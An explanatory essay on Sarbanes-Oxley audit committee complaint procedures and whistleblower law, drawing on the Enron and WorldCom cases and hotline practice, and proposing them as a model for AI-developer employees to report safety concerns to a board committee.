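# Sarbanes-Oxley audit committee complaint procedures as a model for reporting AI safety concerns to the board

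## What the complaint procedure is and why Congress required it

The Section 301 procedure lets employees of a company listed on a US stock exchange report doubts about its accounting to members of its board of directors, confidentially and anonymously. Congress required it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. The Act makes the audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's financial reporting, responsible for setting up the procedure, rather than the executives whose figures an employee might question.

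### Who does what in a listed company

Shareholders own a listed company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the accounts. Management, meaning the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the officers under them, runs the business day to day and prepares the accounts. Some directors are also managers, but an independent director is not, and receives no money from the company beyond the fee for serving on the board.

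Boards divide their work among committees. The audit committee oversees the company's accounts and the external auditor, the outside accounting firm that gives an opinion on those accounts. Many companies also have an internal audit department, whose staff check the company's books and controls and report their findings to management, the audit committee, or both.

Directors work part time, and most of what they know about the company comes from management. Enron's board had 15 members in 2001, several of them expert in finance. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) that the board normally met five times a year and that its committee meetings lasted one to two hours. Management supplied the briefing papers. The directors had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers and did not regularly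 meet without management present. Of the audit committee members the Subcommittee interviewed, only the chairman had ever contacted the external auditor outside a formal meeting.

Suppose, then, that an accountant several levels down concludes that the chief financial officer is overstating profits. If she follows the ordinary chain of command, she tells her supervisor, the supervisor tells a department head, and the message reaches the chief financial officer. Anyone along the way can soften it or drop it, and the directors will not know it existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gave this as its reason for the procedure when it put Section 301 into effect. It wrote in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) that management "may not have the appropriate incentives to self-report all questionable practices". It added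 that employees may keep quiet because they fear reprisal. A company can lose a warning that somebody gave, and it can also frighten people out of giving one, and both problems existed at Enron.

### Sherron Watkins at Enron

In 2000 Enron set up four entities called the Raptors, which on paper protected it against falls in the value of its investments. Their main asset was a claim on Enron's own shares, so Enron still bore the risk that a real hedge would have passed to someone else. Even so, the Raptors helped Enron keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its reported earnings within a year. Their outside money came from a partnership that Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, also ran.

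Sherron Watkins, a vice president and trained accountant, went to work for Fastow in June 2001, reviewing assets that Enron might sell. In sworn testimony printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), she described learning that the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million and that no outsider would bear the loss. Colleagues explained the arrangement to her without showing concern. She did not raise the matter with Fastow or the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, because she thought she would lose her job if she did.

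Skilling resigned on 14 August 2001. Watkins then sent an anonymous letter to Kenneth Lay, the chairman, who was returning as chief executive. In her testimony she dated the letter to 14 August, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gives the 15th. She wrote that she feared Enron would implode in a wave of accounting scandals. Within days she had identified herself to the head of human resources, and on 22 August she met Lay for a little over half an hour. He promised to look into her concerns.

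Watkins had asked Enron to keep its regular law firm, Vinson & Elkins, out of the review because the firm had approved many of the transactions. Enron gave the firm the work anyway. Enron's general counsel decided against hiring an independent accountant, and the law firm's outline of the review excluded second-guessing the accounting treatment or analysing the transactions in detail. Arthur Andersen, the external auditor that had approved the treatment, helped by reviewing its own work. Watkins told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that "the point is the accounting treatment" when asked whether a review on those terms could have dealt with her concerns.

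Meanwhile, Watkins's own job was in doubt. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002) reproduces part of an e-mail from Enron's outside lawyers, who had been asked about the risks of firing employees who report improper accounting. The lawyers noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. By 30 August, Fastow had learned who wrote the letter, and the head of human resources told Watkins that Fastow wanted her fired and her computer seized. She kept her job and moved to another department. Years later, on the Whistleblowers Blog, she recalled "a wall of silence about the accounting issues I'd raised".

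Enron's outside directors first heard of the letter on 8 October, nearly eight weeks after she sent it. Company officers attributed it to an anonymous employee, although Lay had known her name since August. Vinson & Elkins reported that its preliminary inquiry had found nothing worth pursuing. The directors recalled hearing that the employee was worried about related-party transactions, with no mention of the Raptors, and Lay, who took part in the discussion, apparently did not correct the impression. None of them asked who the employee was. They did not see the letter until the company had begun to collapse. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

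Watkins testified that Skilling and Fastow had duped Lay, and that Lay had not grasped how serious the situation was. If she was right, the warning lost its force without Lay or anyone else planning to suppress it, because the people who handled it had approved the transactions, had profited from them or trusted those who had.

### Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom

The second episode, at the telecommunications company WorldCom, went differently. In the spring of 2002, the internal audit team led by Cynthia Cooper found that the company had been recording line costs, the fees it paid other carriers to use their networks, as investments in equipment. This spread the costs over several years instead of deducting them from profit at once, which made WorldCom look far more profitable than it was. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She continued, and in mid-June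 she took the findings to Max Bobbitt, the director who chaired the audit committee. The committee heard the evidence and gave Sullivan a chance to justify the entries. On 25 June WorldCom dismissed him and announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion of costs over five quarters.

Cooper's warning reached the audit committee directly and in full, and it produced a public correction in about two weeks. She had other advantages over Watkins. She ran a department with its own line to the committee, and she could point to specific entries that broke plain accounting rules. WorldCom had also just changed its external auditor, and the new firm, KPMG, had no earlier opinion on those accounts to defend. Watkins had no comparable position, and she was challenging structures that two eminent firms had approved. An Enron lawyer had asked her how she could be right and both firms wrong. Access to the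 committee is the only one of Cooper's advantages that a legislature can give to everybody, and Section 301 gives employees something close to it.

### What Congress concluded

Enron's directors defended themselves by saying that nobody had told them about the company's problems. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed 13 of them, and all 13 denied that the board had failed in its oversight. Herbert Winokur, who had chaired the finance committee, said that a director's job was part-time by nature and that no one could blame the board for "problems that have been concealed from us".

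The Subcommittee agreed that directors had been misled in some instances, and it set out how little of Watkins's letter had reached them. But it rejected their defence as a whole, because the board had known a great deal. In February 1999 Andersen told the audit committee that some of Enron's accounting practices "push limits", and no director objected or asked for a second opinion. The board approved Raptor transactions all three times it was asked to in 2000. In April 2001 Winokur's committee received a chart he had requested of the Enron shares at stake in those transactions. It showed that if the share price fell from about $60 to $40 and the Raptor entities' own assets became worthless, Enron would have to produce roughly 35 million shares. The Subcommittee held that the directors' ignorance of other facts showed at best "a lack of diligence and independent inquiry".

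That finding both supports and weakens the case for using the complaint procedure as a model. It makes ignorance a poor excuse, which supports giving directors a channel that makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know. But it also suggests that a lack of information was not the main problem with Enron's board. Had Watkins's letter gone straight to the audit committee, it would have reached people who had heard since 1999 that the accounting was risky and had let it continue. The Subcommittee's recommendations covered accounting practices, conflicts of interest, executive pay and the independence of directors and auditors, but did not include a reporting channel for employees.

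The Senate Judiciary Committee put more weight on the silence of employees. Besides Watkins, it cited press reports of an Enron risk official who said he lost access to financial information after he gave repeated warnings, and of an Andersen partner who was removed from the Enron account after expressing reservations. It concluded that a "corporate code of silence" discouraged people from reporting fraud to the authorities and even inside their own companies. The committee proposed legal protection against retaliation, which became a separate part of the Act.

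The complaint channel came from the Senate Banking Committee, which held ten hearings in February and March 2002 and approved its bill by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June. In its report, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), the committee concluded that audit committees had failed to police the auditors and that many of the failures stemmed from close ties between committee members and management. The report contains very little about complaints. One sentence covers the duty to have procedures for receiving and addressing them, and another credits Senator Debbie Stabenow with the amendment that let employees submit concerns anonymously. The committee named several witnesses who supported its rules on hiring auditors and on independence, but none who supported the complaint procedures.

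WorldCom did not inspire the provision, since the committee voted a week before the company's announcement. The news came before the full Senate passed the bill 97-0 on 15 July, as Senator Paul Sarbanes, the committee's chairman, noted ten days later in the Congressional Record (2002). President George W. Bush signed the Act on 30 July. Congress adopted the procedure with almost no recorded debate about how it should work, and the fullest official reasoning for it is a paragraph the SEC wrote the following spring.

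Directors who are not part of management must have a way to hear from employees, and those directors, not the executives, decide how it works. Employees can use it anonymously, so fear of reprisal is less of a deterrent. The same section of the Act gives the audit committee authority to hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. Judging by Enron, this authority matters as much as the complaint channel, because Watkins's warning went no further than a review by a firm that should not have conducted it.

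### The same problem at an AI developer

Companies that build advanced AI models have begun to make promises about safety that somewhat resemble a listed company's promises about its accounts. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The developer typically promises to test its models for specified dangerous abilities and to apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level. A safety committee is a board committee that oversees the safety of the company's products, here its AI models. OpenAI's board formed one in May 2024. Such committees are new compared with audit committees, which the SEC was already encouraging companies to set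 up in 1940.

Directors of such a company depend on management much as Enron's did. An engineer may believe that colleagues cut a test short, or that a safeguard does not work as the company has publicly said. The engineer would naturally tell a manager, but that manager may also be responsible for the release date, and the board will probably see the test results in a summary that management wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI already have internal channels for such concerns. The question here is whether these concerns could reach a safety committee by a route like the one Section 301 requires for accounting complaints.

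The analogy is imperfect because directors may have little to measure a safety concern against. They can judge an accounting complaint by accounting principles that the company did not write, with an external auditor's help. A safety framework is the developer's own document, and a safety concern is often a forecast of what a model might do. Yet accounting can also depend on expert judgement. The accounting for the Raptors did, and until the autumn of 2001 the experts disagreed with Watkins.

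## What Section 301 requires and how the law protects employees who report

Section 301 directed the SEC to write Rule 10A-3, which bars stock exchanges from listing any company that lacks the required audit committee arrangements. The exchanges put these requirements into their own rulebooks. Nasdaq's version is Rule 5605, as Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* explains. Most listed companies had to comply by their first annual shareholders' meeting after 15 January 2004 or by 31 October 2004, whichever came first. The rule does not cover companies with no listed securities, even if they file public accounts with the SEC, so a privately held AI developer falls outside it.

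### The text of the rule

The complaint procedure takes up one short paragraph, Rule 10A-3(b)(3). The wording in force in June 2026, in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, is the wording the SEC adopted in 2003. It makes the audit committee establish procedures for:

- the "receipt, retention, and treatment" of complaints that the company receives about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing;
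- the confidential, anonymous submission by employees of concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters".

The duty to handle complaints applies no matter who sends them, including suppliers, shareholders and former employees. The SEC did not define "receipt", "retention" or "treatment", though the words imply that the company has a way to receive complaints, keeps a record of them and does something about them. The rule therefore sets no deadline for looking at a complaint and no period for keeping the record. It also doesn't require the company to investigate every complaint or to tell complainants the outcome.

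The employee channel is open to fewer people than the general complaint procedures, but it must offer them both confidentiality and anonymity. The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but does not disclose the name, whereas nobody at the company knows who sent an anonymous one. A channel that made employees give their names would therefore not meet the requirement, even if its staff kept the names private.

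A few commenters wanted to limit the channel to employees who work on financial reporting. The SEC refused because the statute has no such limit. This makes practical sense, since a warehouse worker told to ship goods before the customer wants them may know something about the company's sales figures that its accountants don't. But the SEC did not extend the channel to people employed by other firms. The accounting firm PwC pointed out that investment funds rarely have employees and suggested including the staff of the firms that prepare their accounts. The SEC left that to the exchanges. At an ordinary company, a contractor's complaint falls under the general duty to handle complaints, which does not guarantee anonymity. An AI developer that hires outside specialists to test its models would have the same gap if it copied the wording.

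The paragraph also requires the committee to establish the procedures but doesn't require any director to see the complaints. In *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (2012), Richard Moberly, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, describes the channel as leading directly to independent directors and bypassing executives who might block or soften a warning. He is right about the purpose, since the SEC wanted the procedures to alert the committee before a problem had serious consequences. But the text doesn't clearly forbid a company from having its general counsel receive every complaint and give the committee a quarterly summary, which would put a manager back between the accountant and the directors.

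### What the SEC left to each company

The SEC could have settled such questions in 2003 but chose not to. It received more than 185 comments on its proposed rule, and the commenters who addressed the complaint procedures disagreed about whether the SEC should prescribe them in detail.

The minority in favour of a national standard were mainly consultants and companies that sell complaint services, along with several investors. AuditConcerns and The HR Hotline had an obvious commercial interest in such a standard. Support from the California Public Employees' Retirement System, the State of Wisconsin Investment Board and the Teamsters union carries more weight because they had no hotline to sell. The American Bar Association, Nasdaq, several of the largest accounting firms and various companies wanted audit committees to design their own procedures. They also had an interest in the outcome,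 because detailed rules would have bound them or their clients.

The SEC sided with flexibility because listed companies ranged from very small businesses with few employees to multinationals with thousands of staff in many countries. A procedure that suited one company might be useless or wasteful at another. The SEC estimated that the exchanges and Nasdaq listed about 7,250 issuers, of which fewer than 250 met its definition of "small entities". It had also asked what the new audit committee requirements would cost but received no specific data, so it had little basis for imposing a particular system on every company.

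This reasoning applies much less to advanced AI. Few companies develop the most capable models, and none of them is a small business by the standards the SEC had in mind. A regulator could set deadlines and rules on who sees a report without having to accommodate thousands of dissimilar firms. A better argument for flexibility in AI would be that nobody yet knows which procedures work, but that argument weakens as experience accumulates.

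### Independent members, advisers and money

Three other requirements in the rule determine what the committee can do with a complaint once it has one.

Every audit committee member must be independent. A member may not accept any fee from the company beyond directors' pay, or be an "affiliated person", which broadly means someone who controls the company or is under its control. The ban on fees also covers payments to a member's spouse or minor child, and to a law, accounting, consulting or banking firm in which the member is a partner or senior officer. Companies and their advisers asked the SEC to allow small payments. The SEC declined because Congress had banned "any" such fee, and added that a company could easily find another supplier if the amount was trivial.

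The company must pay for the lawyers and other advisers the committee hires, and the committee decides how much funding is appropriate. Most commenters opposed a cap on this funding because they thought it would defeat the purpose, and the final rule has none. The SEC also made companies pay the committee's ordinary administrative expenses, as commenters had suggested. The committee also hires and oversees the external auditor, and resolves any disagreement between the auditor and management over the accounts.

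Together these powers would have let Enron's audit committee commission the independent accounting review that Sherron Watkins never got, but would not have required it to do so. According to a footnote in the SEC's release, the committee need not retain independent counsel and may take advice from the company's regular law firm. A committee could therefore comply with the rule and still send a complaint to a firm that had approved the transactions in question, as Enron's management did.

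### Delisting, after a chance to fix the problem

An exchange must refuse to list, or must delist, a company that doesn't meet the requirements. Because delisting takes away the market on which shareholders trade their shares, Congress required that companies first have a chance to correct defects. The SEC thought the exchanges' existing procedures, which give a company notice, a hearing and an appeal, would generally be enough. Some commenters wanted a fixed deadline of 30 or 90 days, but the SEC left the timing to the exchanges. A committee member who loses independence for reasons beyond his or her control can stay until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever is shorter.

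The threat of delisting works well enough when a company has no audit committee, since the defect is easy to see and the threat is serious. It works poorly when the complaint procedure is bad. A company with a hotline that nobody answers still has procedures on paper, and an exchange would be reluctant to punish shareholders for a failure by management or the committee. The exchange may also never find out. The company must notify it promptly once an executive officer becomes aware of material noncompliance, so disclosure depends on the managers the channel is meant to bypass. The SEC considered requiring companies to confirm their compliance periodically but decided against it. The rule also gives an employee no legal claim of her own if her complaint is lost or ignored.

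### New listings and controlling shareholders

A company that has just gone public gets time to find independent directors. Before a first share sale, the board often consists mainly of venture investors and insiders, and good outside candidates may hesitate to join when the sale might not happen. The audit committee needs at least one independent member on the day of listing, a majority within 90 days, and only independent members within a year. This grace period applies only to independence, so the complaint procedure must exist from the day of listing. So for up to a year, employees may be reporting to a committee that includes an investor's representative or an insider.

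When one person or group, such as a founder, holds more than half the votes, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq excuse the company from several governance rules, including the one requiring a majority of independent directors, but not from Rule 10A-3. Under that rule, a founder who is also chief executive can't sit on the audit committee. A large shareholder who is not an executive may be able to, depending on whether he or she controls the company. Anyone who holds no more than 10% of the voting shares and is not an executive officer is presumed not to control it. Above 10% there is no presumption either way, and the company has to look at the facts.

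The SEC's independence rule keeps audit committee members free of financial ties to the company, but it doesn't stop a controlling shareholder from choosing them. The SEC's draft would have disqualified the "designee" of an affiliate. Commenters objected that every director at a controlled company might then count as a designee, because the controlling shareholder has the power to elect them all. The SEC dropped the word, but warned that an affiliate cannot evade the rule by sending a representative who follows its directions. It also refused to let a controlling shareholder's representative observe the committee's meetings at US companies, though it allowed this at foreign ones. A founder with most of the votes can still elect every member of the audit committee and decline to re-elect any of them. A safety committee at a founder-controlled AI developer would have the same weakness.

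### What Section 806 covers

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, not Rule 10A-3, protects employees against retaliation. It forbids a company to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. The current text, in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, lists six: mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, breaches of any SEC rule, and breaches of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee must reasonably believe that a violation has occurred, but she need not be right.

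She must also have told someone on the section's list: a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or anyone working for the employer with authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate misconduct". The last category should include whoever receives reports under the Section 301 procedure, though Section 806 does not mention audit committees or the outside companies that often answer hotlines.

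Section 301 covers concerns about "questionable" accounting, while Section 806 protects reports of suspected violations. So an accountant who thinks an estimate is lawful but far too optimistic can use the complaint channel, but may have no protection if her employer punishes her for it.

People disagreed from the beginning about how broadly to read the six subjects. The legal scholar Robert Vaughn argued soon after the Act passed that it could protect people who reported health and safety violations or the suppression of information about product risks. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) found that judges in the early cases read the Act much more narrowly, refusing to protect employees who had disclosed fraud in general rather than fraud connected with securities. An engineer who reports that her employer has concealed an AI model's dangerous ability might be protected under Vaughn's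 reading. Under the narrower one, she would have to show that she reasonably believed the company was deceiving its shareholders. Many safety concerns involve no such deception, and employees who report them would need protection from a different law, such as the statutes that some legislatures have begun to write for AI developers' employees.

### What an employee has to prove

An employee who suffers retaliation complains first to the Department of Labor, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates. Either side can then ask for a hearing before one of the department's administrative law judges, and can appeal the judge's decision to the department's Administrative Review Board. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who wins can get her job back with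 her old seniority, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees.

The burden of proof favours the employee. She has to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in how her employer treated her, which is easier than showing that it was the main reason or that she would have been treated differently without it. The employer then loses unless it proves that it would have done the same anyway, and it must do so by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities.

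In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee suing under Section 806 must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer bore the employee any ill will. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on commercial mortgage securities for the bank UBS, told his supervisor that people on the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him, he sued, and a jury found in his favour. The federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court reversed that decision.

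This matters because employers seldom write down that they want to retaliate. A manager may sincerely think that someone who keeps raising objections is a poor colleague, and firing them for that reason can still be unlawful. But the ruling did not settle what counts as a contribution. According to Moberly, the Administrative Review Board has treated a report as a contributing factor if it "tends to affect in any way" the employer's decision. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict a second time because the trial judge had given the jury a very similar definition.

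Reporting anonymously is safer, but it makes a later retaliation case harder to win, because the employee must show that her employer knew or suspected that she made the report. If she used the Section 301 procedure anonymously and lost her job a month later, she would have to identify herself as the source and then prove that somebody at the company had already guessed it was her.

### Reports to the authorities

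Section 1107 of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly harm someone in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. Harm includes interfering with the person's employment, and the maximum prison sentence is ten years. The section applies even if the employee's company is not publicly listed and the offence does not involve accounting. But it does not cover someone who has spoken only to a manager or an audit committee, and prosecutors, not the employee, decide whether to bring a case.

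Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone who gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of what the authorities collect. The Act also has its own ban on retaliation, with stronger remedies than Section 806. Employees can sue in federal court without going to the Department of Labor first, and can recover twice their lost pay.

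For eight years it was unclear whether people who reported only inside their companies could get those remedies. Paul Somers, a vice president of the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior management that his supervisor had eliminated some of the company's internal controls, and the company fired him shortly afterwards, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Clarifies Whistleblower Under Dodd-Frank*. He had not gone to the SEC, but a federal appeals court allowed his Dodd-Frank claim. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections*, the court reasoned that few employees would report both internally and to the SEC, so reading the law to require a report to the SEC would leave hardly any use for the protection of internal reports.

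The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling unanimously in February 2018 that Dodd-Frank's protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. The Court applied Congress's definition of a whistleblower as a person who gives information to the SEC.

An employee who reports only through the Section 301 procedure is therefore left with Section 806. The law firm Goodwin, in *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018), warned that the *Digital Realty* ruling might encourage employees to skip internal reporting and go straight to the SEC. The SEC's award rules partly offset that incentive. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her claim to an award as if she had come to it on the day of her internal report. But that rule doesn't protect her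 job, and if the company dismisses her before she contacts the SEC, *Digital Realty* denies her the stronger Dodd-Frank remedies for that dismissal. A careful lawyer would tell her to write to the SEC before she writes to the audit committee, or at the same time. Dodd-Frank thus gives employees a reason to treat the internal channel as optional, eight years after Congress required every listed company to set one up.

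### How often employees win

Section 806 looked strong in 2002. Vaughn called it the most important whistleblower protection law in the world, and employers' lawyers complained that it went too far. To test these expectations, Moberly obtained every OSHA decision on complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005, and every administrative law judge's decision up to June 2006. There were more than 700 decisions, including unpublished ones. He and his assistants coded each for its outcome and the reasons given. Two law students coded the OSHA decisions, and they agreed about 96% of the time on a random set of 52 that both coded.

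| Outcome | OSHA investigation | Administrative law judge |
|---|---|---|
| Decision for the employer | 348 (70.9%) | 87 (37.8%) |
| Decision for the employee | 13 (2.6%) | 6 (2.6%) |
| Employee withdrew | 72 (14.7%) | 92 (40.0%) |
| Settlement | 57 (11.6%) | 42 (18.3%) |
| Sent to arbitration | 1 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Total | 491 | 230 |

Employees won 3.6% of the cases that OSHA decided and 6.5% of those that the judges decided. Airline workers who complained to OSHA under the statute from which Congress had copied the burden of proof won 9.8%, and workers who reported nuclear safety problems won 2.9%.

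The low rate could mean that most complaints were bad, which is roughly how corporate defence lawyers explained it to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). Moberly's coding points to other causes as well. About two-thirds of cases at OSHA, and nearly all of those before judges, failed on legal grounds, so nobody decided whether the employer had retaliated. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the deadline for complaining, which was then only 90 days. Others worked for a privately held subsidiary or contractor of a listed company, and the judges held that the Act did not cover them. When OSHA did consider why the employer had acted, it found for the employee in 10.7% of cases, compared with 55.6% for judges. Judges reached that question very rarely, so their figure is uncertain, but Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying a burden of proof that Congress had designed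 to favour employees.

The outcomes in the table can also make employees look less successful than they were. Employers may settle the strongest claims before anyone rules on them, and OSHA counts both settlements and employee wins when it reports how many complaints had merit. Almost half the employees who withdrew cases that were before a judge were moving them to federal court, and Moberly did not track the outcomes there. But some employers settle weak claims to avoid publicity.

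Employees fared worse in later counts. By 30 June 2010 the Department of Labor had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Moberly's follow-up, based on figures from the department, found that employees had won 1.8% of the 1,260 cases that OSHA had decided by the end of 2011. The two totals don't match exactly, perhaps because they count different stages of the process. Another 318 cases settled. If every settlement counts as a success, employees succeeded in a little over a fifth of the cases that were decided or settled. For three fiscal years, 2006 to 2008, OSHA decided no cases for employees, and employers won 488 decisions in a row. Government audits in 2009 and 2010 found that OSHA lacked the resources to investigate properly and that its investigators often lacked the training for complex cases.

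Congress fixed several of these problems in 2010. It doubled the filing deadline to 180 days and added subsidiaries whose results appear in the parent's accounts, which the original text (U.S. Department of Labor, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, 2002) had not named. It also confirmed the right to a jury and banned agreements that force employees into private arbitration. The Supreme Court extended Section 806 to employees of private contractors in 2014 and later decided *Murray*. Almost all the decisions in these counts predate these changes, so they are poor evidence of an employee's chances today. They do show that a generously worded statute can give very little protection for a decade if the agency in charge is short of money and reads it narrowly.

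### Whether the channel invites people to expose themselves

Given this record, critics can argue that an employer that opens a reporting channel encourages staff to take a risk, and that they would have done better to keep quiet if the law then fails them. The risk is real, but estimates of its size vary widely. Moberly cites Ethics Resource Center surveys of private-sector employees, in which 22% of those who reported misconduct in 2011 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 12% in 2007. He also cites work by Alexander Dyck and colleagues on US corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004, in which 82% of the employees who exposed the fraud were dismissed, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The surveys include all kinds of misconduct, much of it minor, while the fraud research covers major cases that became public. The risk for someone with a serious accounting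 complaint probably lies between the two.

The argument also depends on employees relying on the legal protection when they decide whether to report, and some evidence suggests that they do. Bame-Aldred and colleagues gave financial professionals a hypothetical case of accounting fraud and told only some of them about the Act's protections. Those who were told said they were far more willing to report, even when the case made retaliation likely. Answers about a hypothetical case are weak evidence of what people would do when their own jobs were at risk. But if the effect is real, employees in the Act's first decade took risks because they were counting on a remedy that OSHA almost never granted.

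But employees who have no formal channel usually report anyway. Watkins had none and wrote to the chairman, and within weeks the man she had accused wanted her fired. An employee without an anonymous route has to go to a supervisor or an executive in person, which exposes her more. Anonymity protects her before any retaliation occurs, and it does not depend on OSHA, a judge or her ability to pay a lawyer. The win rates also leave out everyone who reported and came to no harm, since they had nothing to sue over.

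The criticism is therefore strongest when only a few people could have made the report. If thousands of employees could have seen a suspicious invoice, a report about it reveals little about who sent it. If four people worked on a particular set of entries, the chief financial officer can make a good guess, and the employee's safety then depends on Section 806. Employees of AI developers will often be in the second position, because a detailed concern about one model's safety test may come from one of only a handful of people. A company's promise of anonymity protects them less than it protects most accountants, so they depend more on the law against retaliation. Section 806 currently protects them only if the concern also amounts to a suspected fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules.

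## How a report travels from an employee to the audit committee

The rules left the details to companies, but within three years of the Act, US companies' complaint procedures had converged on a fairly standard model, according to Latham & Watkins' *French Whistleblowers* (2005). Law firms supply templates, such as the model procedures in Wachtell Lipton's *Audit Committee Guide 2024*. Jordan observed in *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) that even the extensive commentary on the rules did not tell a committee what to do with a complaint after receiving it.

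Suppose the accountant who believes that her chief financial officer is overstating profits has found sales that the company recorded in December for goods that did not leave the warehouse until January. She decides to report them anonymously.

### Intake

An employee will probably deal with an outside company first. Global Industrial, an industrial distributor, says in *Report Accounting Issues* that it pays a separate firm, EthicsPoint, to run its telephone line so that callers can stay anonymous. The employee calls an EthicsPoint operator or fills in a form on a website, saying what happened, when, and who was involved. The hotline company then writes up the report, categorises it and sends it to the people its client has chosen. At the battery maker Exide Technologies, the outside provider was to summarise and classify each complaint, and translate it if necessary, before anyone at Exide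 saw it.

The category matters most because it usually determines who reads the report next. The person who chooses it is often an operator who has never worked at the company. A summary can also omit the invoice numbers that would have made the complaint easy to check. Texas Instruments' *Accounting & audit hotline* avoids some of these problems by giving accounting complaints their own web form, addressed to the audit committee. But the employee must then recognise her concern as an accounting matter, and a warehouse worker watching the lorries in January might not.

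Many reports do not go through the hotline. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotline services, and its figures exclude organisations with fewer than ten reports that year. At public companies, 36% of reports came through channels such as e-mail, letters and conversations with managers. Organisations that log reports from every source had a median of 2.36 per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that track only telephone and web reports. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that concerns raised with a manager often go unrecorded unless the company makes a point of recording them.

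### The case number and anonymous messages

When the accountant finishes her report, the system typically gives her a case number and a password. She does not have to leave a name or an e-mail address. A few days later she logs in, or phones an operator and gives the case number, to check whether the investigator has left her any questions. She can answer them and, on many systems, attach documents. The hotline company passes her reply to the investigator without identifying her. The two can exchange messages this way for months.

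The investigator cannot ring her, so she can answer questions only if she returns to her report. At the median organisation in 2025, people returned at least once to 31% of the reports they had made anonymously, up from 26% in 2024. An investigator who needs to know which December entries she means may therefore never get an answer and close the case for lack of information. NAVEX excludes such cases when it calculates the share of reports that proved correct, so a board looking at that percentage would not see them.

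### Triage

A compliance officer or a lawyer on the general counsel's staff usually triages the report. That person decides whether it concerns accounting, how serious it is, who should investigate it and who should know about it.

A true report can be dropped at this point if it is short or clumsy. Hornbeck Offshore, which runs supply ships for the oil industry, documents every call to its accounting hotline and has the audit committee monitor them, but it investigates only "those reports that are deemed to be substantive", wording that doesn't specify who decides.

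A report can also go to the wrong department. Suppose the accountant writes mostly about a sales manager who shouts at his staff until they record January sales in December. A hurried reader might file this under workplace civility, NAVEX's category for disrespectful behaviour, and send it to human resources, who would deal only with the shouting. NAVEX advises its clients to classify a report by its most serious issue, which here is the misdated sales, but the reader has to notice that issue to follow the advice.

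Referring a report to another department can also leave an open case marked as closed. In 2025 organisations marked 15% to 25% of reports, depending on the subject, as closed within a day. NAVEX warns that some of these cases are still under investigation in another department. If that department later drops the matter, the central list will still show it as closed.

### Three routing designs

The company's routing rules determine when a director first hears of the report, and which managers hear of it before then.

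Some companies send accounting reports straight to the audit committee. Old Republic, an insurance group, says that it promptly reports every hotline submission to the committee. The hotel owner DiamondRock Hospitality uses EthicsPoint for intake and divides reports by subject. The audit committee is responsible for accounting complaints, another board committee for governance and ethics complaints, and the general counsel for the rest. Direct routing lets the audit committee's chair choose an investigator before the chief financial officer knows about the complaint. But the chair is a part-time director with little or no staff, and may forward the report to the general counsel. If the chair trusts the chief financial officer too much, the rest of the board may never see the report.

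Other companies let management look first. Under Regis Corporation's *Audit Committee Complaint Procedures* (2016), the hair salon company's legal department received accounting complaints and promptly copied them to the chief financial officer, unless they concerned that officer's own conduct. With early notice, the finance department can often clear up a misunderstanding in an afternoon, and it can correct a real error before the company publishes its results. But the exception for complaints about the chief financial officer protects the employee only if she knows whom to accuse. If the accountant knows that the head of her department made the December entries, but not that the chief financial officer ordered them, her report would still go to the chief financial officer.

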